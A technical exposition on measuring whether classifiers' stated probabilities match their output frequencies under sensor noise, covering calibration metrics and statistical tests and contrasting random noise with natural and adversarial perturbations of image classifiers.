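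In *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, Thompson and McCrory (2026) derived the exact mean and variance of the output for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with 0. They tested the formulas on a 12-unit network that estimates the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The differences between the formulas' results and the sampling estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of draws, up to a million draws, as expected if the formulas are exact.

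But an exact mean and variance don't guarantee a correct output frequency. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector is positive whenever the unit's output is above 0. The detector is then positive with probability 0.5. The unit's output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, but a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is above 0 with probability 0.75.

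In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) linearise the network. They keep its ordinary output as the mean and use its gradients to calculate the covariance, as the Taylor estimator does. They prove that, for a single ReLU, no other normal distribution overlaps more with the true output distribution. In the example, linearisation avoids the error and gives the correct 0.5. If the unit's mean input is −0.1 instead, the method treats the unit as always off, although it is active on 46% of readings.

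Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, lose less information. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, report that linearisation stays accurate for such networks even when the noise is large, though they tested a network that computes a mathematical operator, not a classifier. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) explains that linearisation is exact as long as the noise doesn't move any unit across its bend.

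In *Unified Uncertainties*, Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024) compared linearisation with sampling on Two Moons, a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained small networks at a noise level of 0.1 and tested them at levels from 0.25 to 1.0. Linearisation kept a clear decision boundary at every level, while sampling made it ragged, which they count in favour of linearisation. Linearisation also takes much less computation, because sampling multiplies the number of runs by the number of noise draws.

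Linearisation centres its prediction on the output for the noise-free input, so more noise can't move the boundary. A boundary that stays clear is no advantage for estimating output frequency, because at a noise of 1.0, about the radius of a crescent, many readings of a point land on the other side. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues acknowledge that linearisation, unlike sampling, failed to show the growing input uncertainty. Their probabilities also average softmax scores over noisy logits, so they correspond to mean scores, not output frequencies.

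None of these approximations comes with a confidence interval, so work that needs a guarantee still relies on sampling. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds noise to a network's internal representation and counts how often each class wins. It then calculates Clopper–Pearson bounds for all the classes together, because its certificate must hold with a stated probability. An engineer with 100,000 scenes could apply the Taylor formula to all of them and use sampling to check a few hundred chosen at random. If the two estimates differ by more than the sampling error, the noise is too large for the linear approximation.

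## Comparing stated and measured probabilities

Once an engineer has a stated probability f(s) and an estimated output frequency k/n for each of many scenes, they can compare the two using methods statisticians have long used to compare stated probabilities with labels. Most of these methods need only small changes. Some become more informative, because the engineer can run the detector on the same scene any number of times, whereas each case has only one label.

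### Reliability diagrams from labels

To draw a reliability diagram, we sort the labelled cases by stated probability and divide them into bins. For each bin, we plot the share of positive cases against the mean stated probability. Older diagrams plot the share against the centre of the bin instead, which can mislead. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who only says 0 or 1 and is always right. With two bins, the centres are at 0.25 and 0.75, so the forecaster appears to be off by 0.25.

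They also work through a small example with 30 cases, ten of them positive:

| Stated probability | Cases | Mean stated probability | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

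ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share positive − mean stated probability|

Here it is about 0.19, and most of it comes from the seven cases with scores of 0.7 or 0.8.

The ECE depends on how the cases are binned. It is 0.09 with one bin for all 30 cases, 0.15 with two equal bins, and 0.24 with a separate bin for each distinct score. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin but not between bins. The diagram also depends on the bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams.

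Chance also inflates the ECE. If a bin holds 20 cases and each has a 0.5 probability of being positive, the share of positives differs from 0.5 by 0.09 on average. A perfectly calibrated detector therefore has an ECE above zero on almost any finite dataset, and narrower bins raise it further because they hold fewer cases.

### Replacing labels with output frequencies

The output-frequency version keeps the horizontal axis and replaces the share of positive labels with the mean of k/n over the scenes in each bin. Nobody has to know which scenes are truly positive. For the three detectors in the running example, with a noise of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, five scenes would give these points:

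| Scene value | Output frequency | Stated, slope 5 | Stated, slope 17 | Stated, slope 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.97 | >0.99 |

The slope-17 points lie almost on the diagonal. The slope-5 points form a curve steeper than the diagonal, the usual sign of underconfidence. The slope-50 points are too close to the left and right edges.

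Binning can hide errors here as well. Suppose two scenes in the same bin both have a stated probability of 0.8, but their output frequencies are 1.0 and 0.6. The average frequency is 0.8, so the bin's point is on the diagonal, although the stated probability is off by 0.2 for each scene. As shown earlier, scenes with the same score can differ like this if noise moves the logit much more in one than in the other.

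Labels could not reveal such a pair, because each case has only one label, and a positive label is compatible with a true probability of either 1.0 or 0.6. The best available remedy is to compare groups of cases. Lane describes a grouping diagram that uses input features to split the cases in each bin into two groups, choosing the split that makes the groups' accuracies differ most. The diagram requires those features and shows only errors that the split separates.

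With output frequencies, we can calculate the gap k/n − f for each scene and plot each scene as its own point. The average size of these gaps is always at least as large as the weighted average size of the bins' gaps. If the average over scenes is small, the binned diagram will therefore be good too, but the diagram can also look good when individual scenes have large gaps.

The largest gaps between stated and measured probabilities need rechecking, because chance can produce them. Suppose the stated probability is 0.8 and exactly right for each of 1,000 scenes, and the engineer uses 100 draws per scene. Each measured probability then has a standard error of 0.04, and the largest of the 1,000 gaps will typically be about 0.14. Running the scenes with the largest gaps again, with fresh noise, shows which gaps are real.

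### Removing the sampling noise from the gap

Squaring the gap and averaging over scenes gives an overall measure, but random error in k/n inflates it. If the true output frequency is q, the expected squared gap is

E[(k/n − f)²] = (q − f)² + q(1 − q)/n

The second term is the variance of k/n. We don't know q, but the expected value of (k/n)(1 − k/n) is q(1 − q)(n − 1)/n. Dividing it by n − 1 gives exactly the variance we need to subtract:

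corrected squared gap = (k/n − f)² − (k/n)(1 − k/n)/(n − 1)

Suppose a detector's stated probability and true output frequency are both 0.8 for every scene. With ten draws per scene, the uncorrected squared gap averages 0.016, which looks like a typical error of 0.13. The corrected squared gap averages zero.

The corrected value for a single scene can be negative. For example, with 76 positives in 100 draws and a stated probability of 0.8, it is 0.0016 − 0.0018 = −0.0002. Negative values should stay in the average, because replacing them with zero would bring back the bias. The engineer takes the square root only after averaging over all scenes.

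Two draws per scene are enough for an unbiased average, so when the number of runs is limited, testing many scenes a few times each is better. Judging a particular scene still takes hundreds of draws. With one draw, the correction becomes 0/0, so it can't be applied to a squared gap calculated from single labels.

### Which way the error goes

Squaring the gap between stated and measured probability hides whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Lane counts 82 major calibration measures and sorts them into four families for classifiers and a fifth for object detectors. The classifier measures score cases one at a time, group them into bins, fit a smooth curve, or add up errors in order of confidence. Few of these measures show the direction of the error.

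Sumler and colleagues study the consistency of probabilistic algorithms, including those that track moving targets. By consistency they mean whether a system's errors fit its stated uncertainty, not whether it repeats its outputs. Their measure for a binary classifier is the average of (f − y)·logit(f), where y is the label. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. If we replace y with the output frequency, the scene at 0.1 gives −0.11 for slope 5, 0.01 for slope 17 and 0.76 for slope 50. The signs are right, but a larger score doesn't always mean a larger gap. The slope-5 detector has the largest gap, 0.22, yet the slope-50 detector scores far higher with a gap of 0.15 because the measure multiplies its gap by a logit of 5.

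### Testing for exact agreement

The simplest test uses one scene and calculates how likely a count at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the stated probability f were the true output frequency. Under that assumption, the count follows a binomial distribution with n draws and probability f. For 841 positives in 1,000 draws, the slope-17 detector's stated probability of 0.8455 gives a p-value of about 0.7, so the count is consistent with it. The other two detectors' p-values are practically zero.

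Testing 1,000 scenes at the 5% level would reject about 50 of them even if every stated probability were right. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a scene is rejected only if its p-value is below 0.00005. At a stated probability of 0.8 with 1,000 draws, this raises the smallest detectable gap between the stated and measured probabilities from 0.025 to about 0.05. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejected scenes, which suits an engineer who wants a list of scenes to investigate.

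A pooled chi-squared test asks whether all m scenes agree at once:

X² = Σ (k_i − n·f_i)² / (n·f_i·(1 − f_i))

Each term is a squared gap divided by its expected variance, so X² should be close to m. For labels, Silva Filho and colleagues explain that this type of test needs several cases with the same score, but continuous scores rarely repeat. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test therefore groups cases into bins. Repeated readings make bins unnecessary, because each scene is already a group of n outputs.

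The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation if a count is likely to be near 0 or n. Suppose a detector states 0.99995 and gives one negative output in 1,000 draws. That result adds 18 to X², compared with 1 for a typical scene, even though it happens in about 5% of runs when 0.99995 is correct. The three-class version of the survey's 30-case example has the same weakness. Its Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is 25.3 (p = 0.0003), but 16.9 of that comes from one group, in which a class occurred 3 times and the classifier's probabilities gave an expected count of 0.4. Silva Filho and colleagues include the calculation only as an illustration, since the test works satisfactorily with more than about 400 cases.

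Simulation avoids the approximation. In a test credited to Vaicenavicius and colleagues, we keep the stated probabilities, draw new labels from them many times, and calculate the chosen calibration measure for each set of labels. The p-value is the share of simulated values above the value for the real labels. For the three-class example, the ECE averaged over the classes is 0.1787, and 1,000 simulated label sets give p ≈ 0.016, about 50 times the Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value for the same data. For output frequencies, we draw each count k from a binomial distribution with the stated probability and recalculate X² or the mean squared gap.

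Each scene needs its own noise draws in these pooled tests. If all scenes share the same 1,000 noise samples, an unusual sample affects many counts in the same direction, and X² varies more than the test assumes.

Bröcker and Smith (2007) add the same kind of simulation to the reliability diagram. They resample the stated probabilities, draw outcomes as if those probabilities were right, and recalculate the observed frequency in each bin. A vertical consistency bar around the diagonal shows the range that contains most of the simulated values. A point outside its bar is hard to explain by chance. With 50 labelled cases at 0.8, a 95% bar extends about 0.11 in each direction. With 50 scenes and 100 draws of each, it extends only 0.011. The bar still applies only to the bin's average, so it can't reveal the pair of scenes at 1.0 and 0.6.

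### Comparing totals

A detector's stated probabilities also predict how many positives there should be in total. Singh, Jurić and Ivezić (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects*, use this to test a classifier called pneo. It estimates the probability that a moving point of light is a near-Earth object, one whose orbit comes within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A single night's images don't reveal the object's distance, so pneo averages over all possible distances, using a model of the Solar System's asteroids and comets. With P_j as the stated probability and y_j as the label, the test statistic is

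Z = Σ (y_j − P_j) / √(Σ P_j(1 − P_j))

The denominator is the standard deviation the total would have if the stated probabilities were right. Singh and colleagues treat ratios between about −2 and 2 as consistent with calibration, and ratios beyond 3 in either direction as a systematic error.

On 800,000 simulated observations, pneo predicted 10,542.6 near-Earth objects and there were 10,550, which gives Z = 0.25. The simulated objects came from pneo's own population model, so this result tests the calculation but not the population model. On 499 real discoveries, pneo predicted 312.0 and there were 305. It did less well on already catalogued objects in alerts from the Rubin Observatory, where it predicted 68.9 and there were 81. Singh and colleagues suggest that the catalogue contains more near-Earth objects of certain types than the population model does. The astronomers' current tool,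 digest2, scores objects from 0 to 100 to rank them. If these scores were read as percentages, they would predict 1,349 near-Earth objects in a sample that contains 287.

Z grows with sample size, so it measures the strength of the evidence for an error rather than the error's size. Singh and colleagues therefore also estimate a single factor by which the stated odds must be multiplied to fit the labels. For the simulated objects, this factor was 1.01 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.08).

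The stated probabilities can add up to the right total even when each one is wrong. Suppose half the scenes in the running example have the value 0.1 and half −0.1. The slope-5 detector's stated probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, but its output frequencies are 0.84 and 0.16. Both pairs add up to 1, so Z stays near zero for any number of draws, and so does the logarithm of the odds factor. Spiegelhalter's z statistic, one of the measures in Lane's review, multiplies each error by 1 − 2f before adding. This weight changes sign at 0.5, so the two errors no longer cancel, and 100 draws give a z of about −4.5. The statistic ignores errors at a stated probability of exactly 0.5. Lane also cites experiments in which it detected deliberately introduced miscalibration less clearly than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

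### Setting a tolerance

No detector's stated probability is likely to equal its output frequency exactly, so a test with enough draws will reject almost any detector's. Lane makes the same point about labels, noting that real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly. The 60,000 draws calculated earlier for the slope-17 detector were all of one scene. With 1,000 such scenes, a test on the total count would reject its stated probability just as reliably with 60 draws per scene. The chi-squared test would need about 700 per scene, because it does not take into account that all the errors have the same sign. These rejections would have no practical importance, because the error is only 0.004.

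The engineer can avoid this by choosing a tolerance, such as 0.05, before the test. If the whole confidence interval for the output frequency lies within 0.05 of the stated probability, the detector passes for that scene. If the whole interval lies outside that range, it fails. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

The earlier interval for 841 positives in 1,000 draws was 0.817 to 0.863. The slope-17 detector passes because this interval lies within its acceptable range of 0.796 to 0.896. The slope-5 and slope-50 detectors fail because the interval lies entirely outside their ranges, which are 0.57 to 0.67 for slope 5 and 0.94 upward for slope 50. With a tolerance of 0.02, the slope-17 detector's range begins at 0.826, inside the interval, so the test is undecided. A new test with about 4,200 draws would give this detector an 80% chance of passing at that tolerance. More draws help a good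 detector pass a test with a tolerance, but make rejection more likely in a test for exact agreement.

The tolerance should reflect the decision that depends on the output frequency, and it can't usefully be smaller than the error from the noise model. If the noise level is known only to within 10%, the output frequency for this scene could be from 0.82 to 0.87. A tolerance of 0.01 would then test the noise measurement as much as the detector.

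For a whole set of scenes, the engineer can apply a tolerance to the corrected mean squared gap. Bootstrapping gives an interval for this mean. The engineer draws as many scenes as the set contains, at random and with replacement, recalculates the mean, and repeats this many times. A second limit, on the share of scenes with large gaps, is also useful because the mean can be small even if a few scenes are badly wrong.

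### Diagrams without fixed bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the bins. Their method, CORP, assumes only that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the cases by stated probability and treat each distinct value as a group.
2. Find two neighbouring groups where the second has a lower share of positives than the first.
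3. Merge them and calculate their common share.
4. Repeat until the shares never decrease.

In the 30-case example, this produces four groups, with observed shares of 0 for a score of 0, 0.22 for scores from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.40 for scores from 1/3 to 0.8, and 1 for scores of 0.9 and above. The third group is much wider than any of the five original bins because cases with a score of 0.8 were positive less often than cases with a score of 1/3. In the Niamey rain forecasts from the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 model runs, all forecast probabilities from 21/52 to 42/52 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.481.

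The result doesn't depend on the number of bins chosen. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that statisticians had long used the same algorithm to correct probabilities, but only recently to draw reliability diagrams. CORP also measures how much a score, such as the mean squared error, improves when the merged shares replace the stated probabilities. With the mean squared error, this improvement can't be negative, so chance inflates it, just as chance inflates the ECE.

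Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the estimated curve would probably lie if the stated probabilities were right. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve might lie. Testing whether the true curve is within a set tolerance of the diagonal requires the confidence band. Both bands assume that cases are independent or at least exchangeable, which successive video frames usually aren't.

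The same algorithm works with k/n in place of the labels, and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends CORP beyond yes-or-no outcomes. But CORP assumes that the frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and this is less safe to assume for output frequencies. If a detector gives many dim scenes a stated probability of 0.8 and many bright ones 0.7, the true output frequency could be lower at 0.8 than at 0.7. CORP would then merge the two groups and show a flat line.

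Kernel smoothing doesn't need this assumption. It estimates the frequency at each stated probability as a weighted average over all cases, with the largest weights for the nearest ones. A small change in a case's stated probability therefore changes the curve only slightly, whereas in a binned diagram it can move the case into the next bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran developed a widely used version with a Gaussian kernel reflected at 0 and 1, so that no weight falls outside the possible range. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) used this version with a width of 0.1 and found that the curve mostly agreed with a binned diagram of the same results.

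The smoothing width replaces the number of bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the scores on the logit scale and shows that the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(Nw), where N is the number of cases and w is the width. Halving the width therefore requires about twice as many cases to guarantee the same accuracy. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets the width by a rule and draws the curve thicker where there are more cases. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that these plots revealed a flawed correction method but made it hard to choose between two better ones, because the plots don't show how well the scores separate the classes.

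### What a calibration measure can guarantee

The binned ECE estimates the average difference between each stated probability and the true label frequency at exactly that value. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) require a calibration metric to be testable, meaning that a finite dataset can give a reliable estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions.

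The theoretical ECE is actionable, meaning that for any threshold, a user who acts on the stated probabilities loses at most the ECE compared with someone who first corrects them optimally. But the ECE isn't testable when scores vary continuously, because almost every score then occurs only once, with a single label.

An alternative, distance from calibration, is the smallest average change that would make the stated probabilities perfectly calibrated. It can be estimated reliably from data, but probabilities with a tiny distance can still lead to terrible decisions. If three-quarters of all cases are positive, a forecaster who always says 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster who says 0.751 for every negative case and 0.749 for every positive one is at most 0.001 away, since changing each probability by 0.001 would make them all 0.75. But a user who predicts positive only when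 the probability is above 0.75 would get every case wrong.

Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For every possible interval of stated probabilities, we add up label minus stated probability over the cases in the interval and divide by the total number of cases in the dataset. The error is the largest absolute value of these results. In the 30-case example, the worst interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The stated probabilities of its 13 cases add up to 8.3, but only 4 of the cases are positive, so the error is 4.3/30 = 0.14. We can estimate this quantity well from finite data.

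The guarantee for cutoff error covers only corrections that preserve the order of the stated probabilities, and the possible loss is at most twice the cutoff error. Rossellini and colleagues consider this restriction sensible because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In 100 simulations with 500 cases each, losses from miscalibration tended to be small when ECE or cutoff error was small, but distance from calibration predicted these losses poorly.

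*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proves that no testable measure can guarantee that users who simply choose the best action for each stated probability could not gain by remapping that probability. This holds even with unlimited data and perfectly calibrated forecasts. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents a measure, rankECE, as both testable and actionable, so by that theorem its guarantee for decisions must be weaker. It defines a measure as testable if we can use it to check whether the error is below a fixed limit, as a test with a tolerance does.

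Repeated readings remove the main obstacle to estimating the ECE. They let us measure each scene's output frequency even when few or no other scenes share its stated probability, so we can test the average gap between the two across scenes. But the guarantees for decisions don't apply here, because they depend on labels.

### Label calibration under noise

Sensor noise also affects label calibration. In the running example, with equally common scenes at 0.1 and −0.1, a detector with slope 20 has perfect label calibration. If the noise doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the label frequency at a reading x becomes sigmoid(5x). At a reading of 0.1, the detector's stated probability is still 0.88, but only 62% of such cases are positive. The output frequency for the scene at 0.1 also falls to 0.69, so the detector is now overconfident about both the label and its own output.

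Sestak drew reliability diagrams at three levels of simulated noise for the star, galaxy and quasar classifiers described earlier. On clean data, XGBoost had the best label calibration. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, where the noise is a fifth of the signal, every classifier was overconfident. An ordinary neural network's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 76.6%, and XGBoost's fell from 94.5% to 76.2%, but both still gave high probabilities to many wrong answers.

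A network trained on noisy examples and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns smooth curves in place of fixed activation functions, both stayed better calibrated than the ordinary network. Sestak connects this with their smoother decision boundaries. They also kept more of their accuracy, at 87.0% and 85.7%, so their confidence could exceed it by less. XGBoost's lead on clean data is a reason to check label calibration at the noise level expected in use.

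Singh and colleagues measured the effect with the total-count statistic. Their classifier treats an object's measured motion as exact, but the motion is less certain when there is less time between the first and last image. They therefore added realistic position errors to 20,000 simulated observations, including 170 of near-Earth objects. The last column shows the share of objects selected at a fixed threshold that were not near-Earth objects.

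| Time between images | Predicted number | Z | Wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 166.1 | +0.71 | 6.3% |
| 15 minutes | 170.2 | −0.04 | 8.7% |
| 10 minutes | 176.0 | −1.06 | 12.5% |
| 5 minutes | 197.9 | −4.49 | 25.6% |

At 15 minutes, the total is closer to 170 than it is without noise, although the selection is less pure. At 10 minutes, the share of wrong selections has doubled, but Z is still well within the normal range. At 5 minutes, the classifier clearly predicts too many. For short intervals, Singh and colleagues recommend averaging over the measurement error inside the classifier. In a simulation of the Rubin Observatory's first year, 15% of observations spanned less than 10 minutes.

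## How adversarial and natural perturbations differ from sensor noise

Like sensor noise, fog and wind that tilts the camera can change the image a fire detector receives. A person can also alter the image on purpose so that the detector misses a fire. A tester can simulate all of these by changing pixels, but only sensor noise has a probability distribution that an engineer can measure in advance. The tester needs a distribution because the output frequency is an average over it.

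| | Sensor noise | Natural perturbation | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the change | Physics of the sensor | Weather, handling, processing | Someone who wants a different output |
| Distribution | Measurable | Assumed, or estimated from field records | None that is independent of the detector |
| Repeated readings | Mostly independent | Similar from one frame to the next | The attacker can reuse a change that worked |
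| True class | Stays the same | Can change | Normally stays the same |
| Suitable summary | Average | Average over an assumed mix | Worst case within a size limit |

Sensor noise doesn't change the scene, so the correct label is the same for every reading. A natural perturbation can change the correct label. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and thick fog can remove every trace of a fire from an image. Attackers usually keep their changes small enough that people still see the original class, because otherwise the classifier's new output might be correct.

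*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. It defines adversarial robustness as the classifier's minimum accuracy over all changes up to a certain size.

### What the integral can include

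The density p(x|s) in the output-frequency integral describes the sensor and would be the same for any detector connected to it.

Natural perturbations need a second average. Let c(s) be the scene under condition c, for instance a certain density of fog. Each altered scene has its own output frequency q(c(s)), and the overall frequency is

q_mix(s) = Σ P(c) · q(c(s))

An engineer can estimate each q(c(s)) by simulating sensor noise, but needs another source for the weights P(c). Weather records may provide them for fog at a particular site, but the engineer will probably have to guess how often somebody bumps into the camera.

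Suppose a detector gives a positive output on 95% of readings of a certain fire in clear air and on 20% in fog. If one day in ten is foggy, q_mix is 0.875, and if three days in ten are foggy, it is 0.725. Neither figure is the frequency of positive outputs on an actual day, clear or foggy. Treating 0.875 as the frequency for independent frames would also wrongly imply that ten frames in a row miss the fire about once in a billion fires. The real figure is about 1%, because fog lasts for many frames and ten misses in a row are fairly common on a foggy day.

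An attack has no such density, because the attacker chooses the change after studying the detector and would choose a different change for a different detector. If the attacker alters the reading after the sensor has added its noise, the detector gives the same output every time it receives the altered reading, so the frequency is 0 or 1.

Past frequencies are a poor guide to the probability of an attack, because that probability depends on what the attacker stands to gain and may rise as soon as someone finds a change that works. So although one could assign a probability to an attack and include it as another condition, the usual approach is to ask whether any change δ of length at most ε alters the output, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs.

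### Why noise rarely finds the shortest way to the boundary

By the earlier formula for linear detectors, independent normal noise changes the output with probability Φ(−d/σ), where d is the distance from the scene to the decision boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through an example with CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.1 and a flip rate of 1%, the distance is

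d = −0.1 · Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.23

A typical noise vector has a length of σ times the square root of the number of inputs, or 0.1 · √3,072 ≈ 5.5. Random changes of this length alter the output only once in a hundred readings, while a chosen change about 1/24 as long alters it every time.

Only movement towards or away from the boundary affects the output. In that direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many inputs there are. The rest of its length lies in the other 3,071 directions. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary can make the whole change in that direction. A random vector of length 0.23 would typically move the reading only 0.004 towards or away from the boundary.

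If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker changes each value by about 0.004 on average, or one step on an 8-bit scale. The noise changes each value by about 26 steps. With only three inputs, a typical noise vector would be 0.17 long, which is shorter than the distance to the boundary. With the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, its length would be 167 times that distance at the same flip rate.

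The attacker has a harder task if they must alter the scene in front of the camera, because the sensor then adds noise to the altered scene. A change of 0.23 puts the scene on the boundary, so half of the readings give the new output. A change of 0.47 gives the new output on 99% of readings, and is only a twelfth of the length of the noise.

### The square root of the number of inputs

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a general version of this result for linear classifiers. They compared the shortest change that alters the output with the longest random change that alters it no more than a chosen fraction of the time. The ratio of the second length to the first grows in proportion to √N, where N is the number of input values. For a fraction of 1%, their theorem puts the ratio between 0.31√N and 1.07√N. With 3,072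 input values, that is between 17 and 59, and the exact calculation above gives 24.

They also trained classifiers to tell handwritten fours from fives, using images of 784 pixels scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier with this many inputs, the normal formula predicts a ratio of 12.

| Classifier | Shortest change found | Random change with 1% flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
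| Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |

The quadratic and cubic classifiers have curved boundaries, but their ratios are only slightly lower. Their test errors were 1% or less, compared with 7% for the linear classifier.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theorem to other kinds of noise, including normal noise with any covariance. The ratio is still about √N if the noise isn't concentrated in the directions to which the classifier is most or least sensitive. For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires the boundary to be locally approximately flat, meaning that it lies between two parallel planes near the closest boundary point. The planes have to enclose the boundary as far out as the noise reaches, which in the CIFAR-10 example is 24 times the distance to the boundary. But the condition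 can fail in a few directions, because the result needs it only for most of the noise.

VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, appears to meet this condition. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant to a linear digit classifier, then used the same constant to predict accurately how much noise VGG-19 would tolerate on 200 photographs. They also predicted that coarse rounding would rarely change an image's label, and most images did keep their label when reduced to 3 bits per value.

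Another test by Franceschi and colleagues was closer to real sensor noise because the amount of noise depended on pixel brightness. They added noise only to nearly white pixels and expected a ratio between half and twice √N. This was roughly right over 30,000 photographs, but images with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than predicted. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise in them is not in a random direction for the network.

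The relation can fail completely when the boundary is strongly curved. Suppose the boundary is a sphere around the scene, again with 3,072 inputs and σ = 0.1. Almost every noise vector has a length between 5.3 and 5.8. The noise therefore changes almost no outputs if the sphere's radius is 5.8, but nearly every output if the radius is 5.3, where the formula for a flat boundary predicts no changes. An attacker has hardly any advantage over chance when the boundary is a sphere.

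When one class occupies a small pocket of the input space, an attacker may reach the pocket with a tiny change, while random noise almost never lands in it. Fawzi and colleagues left one type of support vector machine out of their noise measurements for this reason. It assigns small pockets to one class and everything else to the other, so its tolerance for noise could be infinite for one of the classes.

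### Errors in noise as evidence of adversarial examples

If most networks have nearly flat decision boundaries, their error rates in noise should predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Ford and colleagues tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the smallest change that caused an error. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat boundary predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' errors in noise imply, so no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

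The measured distances are approximate because the search can miss the nearest error and stopped at a distance of 1. The network that departed most from the line was trained on adversarial examples, and its boundaries were farther away than expected from its errors in noise.

Individual images can also depart from the prediction. In one example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues searched for any wrong class, they found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, 38% of noisy copies would cross it. The error rate for one class therefore indicates the distance only to that class. In a CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues report that 0.21% of copies were classified as "frog" at σ = 0.04 and give a predicted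 distance of 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate, and 0.081 would correspond to a rate of 2.1%. The search found an error at 0.159.

A stronger result holds for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to noisy readings rather than the clean scene. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise changes the output with probability μ below one half, the median distance from a reading to the nearest reading with a changed output is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this bound when the boundary is flat.

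In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half of the readings must therefore lie within 0.23 of a different output, whatever the network's internal structure. Reducing the flip rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles this maximum median distance, to 0.48. For the median distance to reach 1, the flip rate would have to be below 10⁻²³, which no sampling method could confirm without strong assumptions. So a detector can give the same output with frequency 0.999999, report that frequency correctly, and still be easy to fool.

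### Distance and flip probability rank outputs differently

Some researchers have proposed the distance to the nearest input with a different output as a general measure of an output's robustness. Scher and Trügler call this input a counterfactual and argue that the distance is a poor measure of robustness to chance errors. They prefer the probability that the output stays the same, which they call real-world robustness. This probability corresponds to the output frequency, but the error distribution can include any accidental error, not only sensor noise. For a categorical input, such as a customer's occupation, the distribution is a table of the probabilities that somebody recorded one category as another.

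Scher and Trügler illustrate one use of this probability with an insurer whose classifier rejects an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer may want to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision, even if nobody can establish what the right decision was.

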